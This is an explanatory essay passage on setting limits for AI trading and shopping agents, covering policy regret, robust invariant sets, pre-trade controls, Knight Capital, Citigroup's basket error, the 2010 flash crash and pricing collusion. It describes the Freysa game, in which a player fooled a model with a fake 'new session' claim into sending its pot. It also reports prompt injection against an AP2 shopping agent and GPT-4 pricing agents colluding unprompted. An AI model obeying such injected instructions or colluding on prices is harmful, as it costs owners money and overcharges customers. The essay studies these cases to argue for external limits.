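The result changes if the opponent can remember only the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues showed how to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to this case:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks longer than m.
2. Choose one action at the start of each block and repeat it until the block ends.
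3. Give the algorithm the average loss from the block, as if the block had been a single round.

During the first m rounds of a block, the opponent may still be reacting to older actions. After that, it remembers only the current action, so the agent sees how the opponent would respond if the agent had always acted this way. The agent does not need to know m. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Ignoring a constant that increases with m, the average regret per round is about 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. A trading agent may make a million trades, but a purchasing agent that negotiates once a week would take about nineteen years to reach a thousand rounds.

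The assumption of limited memory may seem unrealistic because computers can remember trades indefinitely, though a counterparty that punished an agent forever might give up profitable business. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies opponents who want to maximise their own gains rather than hurt the learner. If both sides use learning algorithms that perform well by the standard measure and whose choices are not too sensitive to recent events, both also achieve low policy regret. Many common algorithms meet these conditions, but an opponent doesn't have to use one. An opponent's self-interest also may not protect the agent much when the opponent gains what the agent loses.

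These results support the view that a market agent's domain is hard to verify. A developer cannot tell from a test of any fixed length whether an opponent is waiting to exploit something the agent did on its first day. Letting the agent learn also does not guarantee that it will eventually do well.

A fixed domain can be coherent despite the proof. The proof's opponent can keep imposing losses on the agent no matter what it does, whereas an agent in a market can often close its positions and leave. If it left after ten losses of 1, it would lose 10 instead of 999. It might miss later profits and so still have high policy regret, but a safety claim only requires that its losses be limited.

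### Bounding the market instead of predicting it

Control engineers design systems such as aircraft autopilots, which must cope with gusts that nobody can predict individually. They assume a range of possible disturbances and look for a robustly controlled invariant set, which is a set of situations in which the system can always stay safe.

Let x be the current situation, u an action that the agent chooses from a permitted set U, and w a disturbance from a stated range W. A set K is robustly controlled invariant if, for every x in K, there is an action u in U that keeps the next situation in K for every w in W. An agent that starts in K can then stay there indefinitely by choosing a suitable action each time. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses essentially this definition and credits it to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas.

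The order of the conditions matters because the agent must choose its action before it knows the disturbance. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) also defines an easier version, in which the agent sees each disturbance before acting. A trader who knew about every price fall in advance would need a much smaller safety margin.

Engineers can find the largest such set by elimination. They start with every acceptable situation and remove those from which no action guarantees an acceptable next step. Some of the remaining situations may have depended on the ones just removed, so they repeat the check until there is nothing more to remove. What remains contains every other robustly controlled invariant set, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023)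 explains. If nothing remains, no rule for choosing actions can keep the system safe under those assumptions.

This method answers the objection that nobody can list opponents' responses, because the developer lists only the effects that matter to the agent. A 5% fall in a share's price costs its owner the same amount whether the cause is bad news, a rival's trick or a new kind of contract. Similarly, car developers assume a limit on how hard the vehicle in front will brake, without listing the driver's possible reasons for braking. The set also remains valid if the market is milder than the developer assumed.

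### A trader who borrows

Suppose an agent borrows money to buy shares, and the share price can fall by a fraction d before the agent has time to act. The lender requires the agent's equity, which is the value of its shares minus its debt, to be at least 10% of the value of the shares.

If the shares are worth P and the equity is E, a fall of d reduces the shares to P(1 − d) and the equity to E − dP. The agent still meets the requirement if E − dP is at least 0.1 × P(1 − d). Dividing by P gives the smallest safe ratio of equity to position before the fall:

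E / P ≥ d + 0.1 × (1 − d)

The table shows this ratio for different assumptions, and the most that an agent with $10,000 of its own money could hold.

| Largest price fall before the agent can act | Smallest safe equity ratio | Largest position with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | $68,966 |
| 10% | 19% | $52,632 |
| 20% | 28% | $35,714 |
| 50% | 55% | $18,182 |
| 100% | 100% | $10,000 |

The last row requires only the assumption that a share's price cannot be negative. An agent that never borrows will always meet the lender's requirement, whatever opponents do and whatever instruments they invent. It can lose all $10,000, but no more. Each higher row allows a larger position but requires a stronger assumption about the market.

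A ratio of 14.5% protects the agent against one fall. To survive another, the agent has to sell shares and repay debt until it is back at that ratio. An agent that starts with $68,966 of shares has $65,517 after a 5% fall, and its equity is $6,552, exactly 10%. It must then sell about $20,300 of shares, or 31% of its position. If it can always do this before the next fall, the situations in which its equity is at least 10% form a robustly controlled invariant set. If a second 5% fall could come before it sold anything, it would need to start with a ratio of 18.8%. If it could never sell and the number of falls were unlimited, only a ratio of 100% would be safe.

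The calculation so far assumes that the agent can sell without lowering the price. In practice its sales add to the fall, which makes d larger. Suppose that selling each tenth of the position lowers the price by 0.5%. Selling 31% would then lower the price by another 1.6%. To be cautious, the developer can assume that this whole drop happens before the agent sells any shares, which makes the total fall about 6.5% and raises the safe ratio to 15.8%.

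But restoring 15.8% requires a larger sale than restoring 14.5%, and the larger sale lowers the price further. With repetition, the calculation settles at 16.1%. As with the forecasts, the developer needs a number that remains correct after the market has reacted to it, and here one exists. In a thinner market, where selling a tenth of the position lowered the price by 5%, the same calculation would settle at about 48%. An agent with $10,000 could then hold only about $20,700 of shares, compared with $62,000 in the first market.

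The developer can therefore fix this domain in advance even though the agent affects the price. But the bound on the price fall is an assumption, and any figure below 100% could be too low. Taking the bound from past prices has the same problem as testing an agent on them. So the argument that a domain is unverifiable still applies to every row of the table except the last.

### When no safe set exists

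Sometimes the disturbances are too large for the available actions to offset. Suppose a market maker has promised to buy whatever its customers want to sell, up to 1,200 shares a minute, but can resell only 1,000 a minute. An opponent who sells it 1,200 shares every minute will increase the market maker's holdings by 200 a minute. Starting from zero, they will reach a limit of 10,000 shares after 50 minutes, and a higher limit would only delay this. If customers could sell at most 1,000 shares a minute, the market maker could resell everything it bought and stay within its limit indefinitely.

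Trodden and colleagues derive general formulas for disturbances so large that no control rule can work. They also consider an attacker who watches the system and waits for the right moment, and note that detecting such an attack does not help if every permitted response is too weak. Their formulas apply to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, so a developer could not use them directly to certify an agent in a real market.

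They also find that the limit depends heavily on whether the system tends to correct disturbances or magnify them. Suppose the market maker's difficulties attract further selling, so that its holdings would grow by 10% a minute on top of what customers already sell. It could then cope with ordinary selling of only about 909 shares a minute, instead of 1,000. This is a small version of the self-reinforcing feedback that Soros described, and the developer would have to know beforehand how strong the feedback is.

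Some positions have no natural bound at all. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so it loses money when the price rises. If the lender again wants equity of at least 10% of the position's value and the price may rise by a fraction r, the safe ratio is:

r + 0.1 × (1 + r)

The equity needed is 32% if the price may rise by 20%, and 120% if it may double. A share's price can rise without limit, so no amount of equity makes a short position safe against every possible rise. Holding any position requires some assumption about the market.

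The charge of incoherence comes closest to being right here. If the developer assumes no limit on the price, no fixed domain can both allow short selling and guarantee that the agent will always meet the lender's requirement. This is because the disturbance is unlimited while the agent's set of actions is limited, and the same problem would arise if the price rose for reasons unrelated to the agent or any opponent. The market maker's problem is easier to solve. If the market maker may refuse to buy once it holds 8,000 shares, and no single sale to it can exceed 2,000, its holdings will never exceed 10,000.

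## Stating the domain as limits on the agent's actions

The rule that lets the market maker stop buying at 8,000 shares is an action limit, and a developer can write much of an operating domain in this form. Some action limits guarantee a maximum loss in any market, and financial regulators have required others for more than a decade. Action limits work only if something outside the agent enforces them, and they block some trades that the owner would have wanted.

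### A check outside the agent

To enforce an action limit, the developer puts a separate program between the agent and the market. The agent can only propose an order. For each proposal, the checking program:

1. looks up what the agent has done so far, such as how much it has spent and what it owns;
2. calculates what those totals would be if the order went through;
3. forwards the order if every total stays within its limit, and otherwise blocks it;
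4. adds a forwarded order to the totals before it considers the next one.

The program doesn't depend on the agent's reason for trading, so it works the same way for a fixed formula and for a language model that a seller has just deceived.

A program that enforces a spending limit can easily count spending too late. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 and proposes five purchases of $400 within a second, before any is completed. If the program counts only completed purchases, its total will be zero at each check, and it will forward all five orders, for a total of $2,000. If it counts each order as it forwards it, it will forward two and block three.

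Common action limits include the following, with invented figures:

| Kind of limit | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above 500 shares | A typing error that adds three zeros |
| Price | Never pay more than $20.50 a share | Buying at any price when few offers remain |
| Total spending | At most $1,000 in all | Small purchases that add up to a large one |
| Position | Never hold more than 2,000 shares | Building up more than the agent could easily sell |
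| Message rate | At most 50 orders, changes and cancellations a second | A faulty program flooding the exchange |
| Instruments and venues | Shares in thirty named companies, on two exchanges | Trading in products the developer never tested |

One limit is rarely enough. With only the first and fifth rules, an agent could sell 50,000 shares in two seconds by placing a hundred orders of 500. A position limit would not stop an agent from repeatedly buying 2,000 shares and selling them at a loss, but a limit on total spending would. A list of permitted tokens might have kept the Ethereum bots out of the trap described earlier, but it would also have prevented some of their profitable trades.

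### A loss limit for any market

Suppose an owner puts $1,000 into an account and gives an agent control of it. The agent has no access to other money. It cannot borrow, sell short or sign any contract that might oblige it to pay more later. Let C be the cash in the account, R the cash reserved for orders that the checking program has already forwarded, and m the most that a new purchase could cost, including fees. The program forwards the purchase only if:

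m ≤ C − R

The account starts with $1,000, and no purchase can cost more than the cash set aside for it, so the cash never falls below zero. Whatever the agent buys may become worthless, but its value cannot be negative. The owner can therefore lose at most the original $1,000.

As with the earlier trader who never borrowed, this limit holds whatever the market or an opponent does. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can specify a fixed operating domain for an agent in a market.

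The program needs the value of m, so the agent may place limit orders but not market orders. A market order for 50 shares at $20 should cost $1,000, but if the price jumps to $25 first, it will cost $1,250. The ban on debt is equally important. If the agent could add $4,000 of borrowed money to a $1,000 deposit, it could buy $5,000 of shares. A 30% fall would then lose $1,500, so the owner would lose the whole deposit and owe $500.

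The limit does not guarantee that the agent will trade well. If the agent loses $2 on each share to a better-informed dealer, as in the earlier example, it can trade 500 shares before the $1,000 runs out. Opponents who know the limit may see that money as a prize, so the owner should deposit only what they can afford to lose. The limit also does not cover harm to others, such as buyers who pay more because the agent has pushed up the price of a thinly traded share.

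If the owner tops up the account to $1,000 every day, the agent can lose up to $30,000 in 30 days and $365,000 in a year. Twenty such agents could lose $600,000 in 30 days. An opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it again after each top-up. If someone reviews the account every seven days and stops the agent when something is wrong, each agent can lose at most $7,000 between reviews.

A daily limit that resets at midnight also lets an agent spend twice the limit within minutes. If the limit is $1,000, the agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. To prevent this, the checking program can add up spending over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day.

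### Limits in trading law

EU law already requires a fixed set of action limits for trading programs. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies before a firm deploys a trading algorithm. The firm must set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
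- its positions;
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to.

These all restrict the algorithm's conduct without specifying how volatile the market may be or who else may trade in it. The regulation's preamble calls for "cautious limits" even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue.

Article 15 of the same regulation adds checks on every order. Firms must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes and limit the number of messages they send. They must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, which avoids the mistake in the five-purchases example. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated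 person has authorised it.

A companion regulation, reproduced in *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to run their own price, value and volume checks. An order that gets past a firm's checks may still fail the venue's. The UK kept both regulations when it left the EU.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes in price or size, or like accidental duplicates. The chief executive must certify every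 year that the controls comply with the rule.

Regulators still find weaknesses in how firms apply these rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined firms that trade with their own money. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the ten firms reviewed varied significantly in their compliance with RTS 6.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, coordinated a similar exercise in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices two years earlier. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had checks on their orders, but that these were not always robust. The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which neither the trader nor the trading desk can override, from soft blocks, which only warn. RTS 6 requires hard blocks. Traders must not be able to get round a hard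 block by slicing a blocked order into smaller pieces, so firms have to apply their limits to the original order, to each piece and to the running total of the pieces.

ESMA also notes that some firms now use neural networks and generative AI to decide what to trade, while older software places the orders, often with no human involved. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA says that firms, when setting their limits, should consider the full range of signals such a model might produce. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), so it changes how supervisors read the regulation but not the regulation itself.

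### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, had a limit that could have stopped one of the best-known failures in automated trading, but no program enforced it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on.

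On 1 August Knight received 212 customer orders carrying this signal, and the eighth server started sending smaller orders to fill them. The old function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

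The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing linked that limit to the system that sent orders. A monitoring screen showed the growing position but not the limit, and employees had to remember the figure and act on it themselves. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too.

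Knight's final position was more than 3,300 times the $2 million limit. If the position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed the limit in under a second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to react. Knight lost about 7% of the position's value, which would have been about $140,000 on a $2 million position.

Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the Market Access Rule. The fault lay in Knight's own software and was not caused by an opponent. An operating domain that listed only market conditions would not have covered the fault, whereas an enforced position limit would have contained it even if no one knew that the old function existed.

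### The Citigroup basket

Citigroup's London trading firm had hard blocks in May 2022, but they applied to the wrong quantity. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Because a price feed was down, the figure the trader checked was minus 58 million, which looked right.

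The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. What happened to the basket after that was:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
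| Sent to an algorithm to sell over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped $255 billion before selling began. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

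The hard block on value allowed up to $2 billion for each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could have passed it with orders worth as much as $698 billion. London had no hard block on the basket's total value, only a soft warning at $100 million. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have stopped the whole basket. Because price data was missing, London's system could not find the total, and the trader could continue past the warning that reported this. A safer check would block an order whenever it cannot calculate the figure it needs.

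The New York limit was almost 70 times the size of the sale the trader intended. It would have caught this mistake, but not a $580 million sale caused by an extra zero. Generous limits work well against errors because errors are often enormous. They protect less against an opponent, who can stay just below the limit and take everything it allows.

### Spending mandates for shopping agents

Payment companies are developing similar limits for AI agents that shop. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in which a customer signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. The cryptographic signature lets merchants and payment companies check that nobody has changed the text. A customer who is present signs the final basket and its price, while one who is away signs conditions in advance, such as one pair of running shoes for at most $120, before Friday. OpenAI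 and the payment company Stripe released a rival protocol the same month. It uses payment tokens that work only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

A dishonest seller might persuade the agent to pay $119 for shoes worth $40. The mandate would not prevent this, because the purchase meets its conditions, but the customer could lose no more than $120. That limit holds only if someone records that the agent has used the mandate, since a seller who could charge it twice might collect up to $240. Some conditions are also harder to enforce than others. A payment company can compare a price with $120, but a person or a model has to interpret a condition such as "comfortable shoes for a beginner".

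*Whispers of Wealth*, a 2026 paper, tested a shopping agent that used AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One attack used prompt injection to push a chosen product up the agent's ranking, and another made the agent reveal the customer's private data. Neither required a forged signature. A customer who signs for the top-ranked product may be approving the attacker's choice, and a spending limit does not protect private data. The test covered only one demonstration agent, and newer models have since replaced the one it used, so the results do not show how often such attacks would succeed today. But the weakness lies in how the agent chooses, which a mandate does not check.

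### Instructions are a weaker kind of limit

Developers can also write a limit into a language model's instructions, for example "never spend more than $1,000". This is easy, but the model then has to interpret and obey the rule while other people try to persuade it not to.

Freysa, an online game launched in November 2024, was a public test of such a limit. A language model controlled a pot of cryptocurrency under instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay a fee to send the model a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The first 481 attempts failed. The next player claimed to be opening a new session with new rules, told the model that its tool for approving transfers was for accepting incoming money, and then offered to contribute $100. The model used the tool and sent the player the whole pot, worth about $47,000.

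The game's designers wanted someone to win eventually, so they let the model send the whole pot. If the software holding the money had refused to release more than 1% of the pot a day, the same message would still have fooled the model, but the player would have received about $470. Newer models may resist this trick, but a developer can only estimate how often a model will obey an instruction. The software's limit is simple enough to test fully or even prove correct.

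The checking program gives this protection only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that knows the password to its owner's bank account could pay from there instead, so the checking program should hold the passwords and keys. The agent also must not be able to change the limits. ESMA applies the same principle when brokers give clients direct access to an exchange, allowing only the broker to set or change the limits on the clients' orders. Asking a second language model to approve exceptions gives much weaker protection, as Anthropic found when its shop's AI manager granted most requests for lenient treatment.

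The agent's instructions remain useful for rules that simple software cannot check, such as "buy only what the office needs". A developer can use a separate program to limit the cost when the agent misjudges such a rule.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit strict enough to stop bad trades will also stop some good ones. The number of good trades it stops depends on the kind of limit as well as its size. Suppose a purchasing agent normally places 100 orders a month: 80 for $200, 15 for $800 and 5 for $4,000, for a total of $48,000. The table compares four possible limits, assuming the agent never places more than 100 orders a month.

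| Limit | Normal orders blocked | Normal spending blocked | Most the agent could spend in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per order | 20 | 67% | $50,000 |
| $1,000 per order | 5 | 42% | $100,000 |
| $4,000 per order | 0 | 0% | $400,000 |
| $50,000 a month in total | 0 | 0% | $50,000 |

The monthly budget gives the same maximum as the $500 limit without blocking any normal orders. But one bad order could use up the whole budget on the first day, and in a busy month the agent could not place a sixth order for $4,000. Adding a limit of $4,000 per order would solve the first problem, but a person would still have to approve the sixth order.

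People often loosen limits that get in their way. Citigroup had a control that stopped trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the limit to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 incident, when the firm returned it to 5%. The FCA found that the 5% limit would have reduced the amount sold. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each limit blocks an order and to use those counts when they review the limit.

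A limit can block an action that would make the agent safer. RTS 6 counts cancellations as well as new orders towards the maximum number of messages. Suppose a market maker is limited to 50 messages a second and has just used all of them when news raises the value of a share. It cannot withdraw its offers until the next second, so faster traders can buy from it at the old price. The developer can avoid this by blocking new orders after 40 messages and keeping the last ten for cancellations.

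## When limits on actions depend on the market

Action limits may not be enough to define an agent's whole operating domain without environment conditions, because what they permit often depends on the market. A prepaid account can cap an owner's loss at $1,000 in any market, but a limit of 9% of trading volume allows more selling as volume rises, and a limit of 100 borrowed shares allows a larger loss as the price rises. Agents that each obey their own limits can also cause a crash together, or overcharge their customers.

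### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

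Much of the account concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

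Such a limit usually makes sense because high volume tends to mean many buyers. That afternoon, however, much of the volume came from fast automated traders who hold contracts only briefly. They had built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They then began passing contracts to one another, which regulators called "hot-potato" trading. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. According to the official account, the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

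The E-Mini fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. By then, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the same fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, because it traded partly by hand and used programs that also considered price and time.

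An environment condition requiring waiting buy orders for the E-Mini to be worth at least half their early-morning value would have stopped the program from starting. By 2:30 their value had fallen 55%, from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The 9% limit could not do this because it was based on trading volume, not on how much more people were willing to buy.

### How resales loosen a volume limit

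A simple model shows how much difference resales could make. Apart from the 9% and the size of the order, its numbers are invented. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k resales within the same minute. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + k)S, so in the next minute it sells:

next S = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + k)S) = 900 + 0.09(1 + k)S

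Its sales settle when they are the same from one minute to the next, which gives:

S = 900 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

The table assumes that the program starts by selling 900 contracts a minute.

| Resales per contract (k) | Sales per minute once they settle | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 990 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | About 1,960 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 90,000 | 13 minutes |

With ten resales, the program sells the whole order long before its rate reaches 90,000 contracts a minute, but by the end it is already selling about 11,000 a minute. Each extra contract it sells in one minute adds 0.99 of a contract to its sales in the next. If k is above about 10.1, each extra contract adds more than one, and sales keep accelerating until the order runs out, though the program stays within its 9% limit in both cases.

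The developer does not control k, which depends partly on trading costs. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013) models two traders who can exploit each other's sales. It finds that they may buy and resell repeatedly to protect themselves, but that high enough transaction costs remove this behaviour from certain equilibrium strategies. Some exchanges reduce these costs by paying rebates to traders who post orders. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading complains in Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* that some firms trade back and forth just to collect the rebates. An exchange that raised its rebates could therefore loosen a volume limit that the developer had already tested.

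### Doubts about the official account

Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market-data firm Nanex, told Euromoney that the fund's program was a red herring. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up ten price levels of buy orders. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports that Nanex also found that the program never took buy orders already waiting in the book and made most of its sales after the price had begun to recover.

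The official figures support the point about timing, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards. But the earlier sales were still large. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the buyers could have covered roughly all the remaining sales. This comparison is crude, because some buyers came only when the price fell.

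The claim that the program never took waiting buy orders is more doubtful. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half the program's sell orders were market orders, which do take waiting buy orders.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-Mini trade during stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May, using records that identified each account. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour on the first three days, then compared changes in these traders' holdings with price changes, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500. In a 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash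 but had contributed to it.

Someone could therefore have studied the fast traders accurately on the three previous days without foreseeing the crash, because the same habits had a different effect when a very large seller arrived. But the true value of k is unknown, because the study does not show how much the fast traders' resales sped up the program. Total volume on 6 May was more than double its recent average, but bad news about European debt would have increased trading anyway.

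The program may have been only one of several causes of the crash. Themis Trading quotes research by Menkveld, based partly on the seller's records, which suggests that the crash came from the interaction of many agents and cannot be blamed on one. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-Mini, including on the day of the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. Still, the program's limit did not make it slow down as buyers disappeared.

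### A fixed number of shares, an open-ended loss

An action limit can also stay the same while the loss it permits grows. Suppose an agent may sell at most 100 shares short and does so at $20, receiving $2,000. If it later has to buy them back at price p, its loss before fees is:

loss = 100 × (p − 20)

The agent loses $4,000 if the price reaches $60 and $10,000 if it reaches $120, although it never exceeds its limit. Someone who had bought the same 100 shares with their own money could lose at most $2,000.

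A rule to buy the shares back at $25 caps the loss at $500 only if the agent can buy at that price. If another company offers to buy the firm overnight, the price may jump from $22 to $60 before anyone can trade, and the agent will lose $4,000.

The agent can close this gap by buying an option that gives it the right to buy 100 shares at $25. If the option costs $50, the agent can lose at most $550 however high the price goes. This limit holds only if the option lasts as long as the short position and its seller is able to deliver the shares. A developer who permits short selling only with such an option no longer has to assume anything about the share price, but does have to assume that the seller will honour the contract, and that assumption is an environment condition.

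### Limits that work separately but fail together

Many traders in the flash crash had sensible limits on their holdings and losses. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes fast traders who first bought from the fund's program but started selling when they reached those limits. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were selling about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors were buying. The limits protected each trader, but together the traders could take on only a fifth of those extra contracts.

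Other limits caused trouble in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were correct and how much the firm stood to lose. According to MarketWatch, the regulators' staff concluded that one firm pausing may matter little, but many pausing at once can leave a market without buyers. The robotaxis in San Francisco caused a similar problem when many waited at dark traffic lights for confirmation.

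Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Many of the sellers were small investors who had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level.

A firm that paused limited its own losses, but its absence harmed people whose orders arrived when few buyers were left. If the firm's operating domain were defined only by what the firm could lose, pausing would look completely safe. Exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60% away from a reference price. If a share's reference price was $40, an investor who sold it for a penny got it back, but one who sold it for $20 lost half its value because the trade stood.

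The firm may still have been right to stop trading, since it might otherwise have gone bankrupt. A developer therefore needs separate evidence about the agent's own losses and about the harm it does to others. More capable agents would not necessarily solve the problem. Gong argues that the effect of AI on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them.

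### High prices without an agreement

Agents that set prices can harm customers while making money for their owners. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6, to 100 customers a week. Each shop's agent may charge any whole number of dollars up to $12. Customers choose the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | First shop's weekly profit | Second shop's weekly profit |
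|---|---|---|
| Both charge $7 | $50 | $50 |
| Both charge $10 | $200 | $200 |
| First charges $9, second charges $10 | $300 | $0 |

If both charge $7, neither can gain by changing its price. If both charge $10, the first shop could earn an extra $100 by cutting its price to $9 for a week. But if the second shop charged $7 from the following week, the first could earn at most $50 a week. Over the two weeks it would earn at most $350, compared with $400 by staying at $10. Two agents that learn this can keep the price at $10 without communicating, and customers pay $300 a week more than they would at $7. Both agents obey the $12 limit, and a limit on losses would never stop them because neither is losing money.

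Several experiments have produced prices above the competitive level in this way. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review studies in which simple learning programs reached such prices independently. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 also reached them quickly, although nobody had told the agents to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' concern about starting a price war partly explained these results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls collusion that no human designed into the agents "autonomous algorithmic collusion".

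Hadfield and Koh report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar effect in a simulated financial market. The learning agents could not see one another's trades and had to infer them from prices, yet they all learned to trade cautiously, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level. This happened because the agents fell into a learning trap. When an agent traded aggressively and lost money because of a random price movement, it stopped trying such trades and never found out that they might usually have been profitable.

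High prices can also result from a simple statistical mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that fit a wrong model of demand to their data and then use it to set prices. Suppose two petrol stations raise their prices by the same amount on the same day and each loses 2% of its sales, because drivers have nowhere cheaper to go. If only one had raised its price, it might have lost 30%. Software that ignores the other station will estimate from the 2% figure that drivers hardly care about price.

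*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German areas with two competing petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. A developer who tested the software against a station that still set prices by hand could therefore have found no problem. A single adopter can sometimes do harm too, as the same review mentions evidence that a seller with faster pricing technology can raise prices for everyone.

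Collusion is less likely when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. In the two-shop example, undercutting pays if an agent values each week's profit at less than 40% of the previous week's. The paper also notes that few public data show what happens in real markets, because companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing. Experiments show that collusion can occur, but they don't show how common it is.

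Agents in different roles can also exploit customers together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that together exploited biases in the language models shopping for customers. As with the signed shopping mandates, a spending limit would cap the cost without improving the models' choices.

### What better limits can repair

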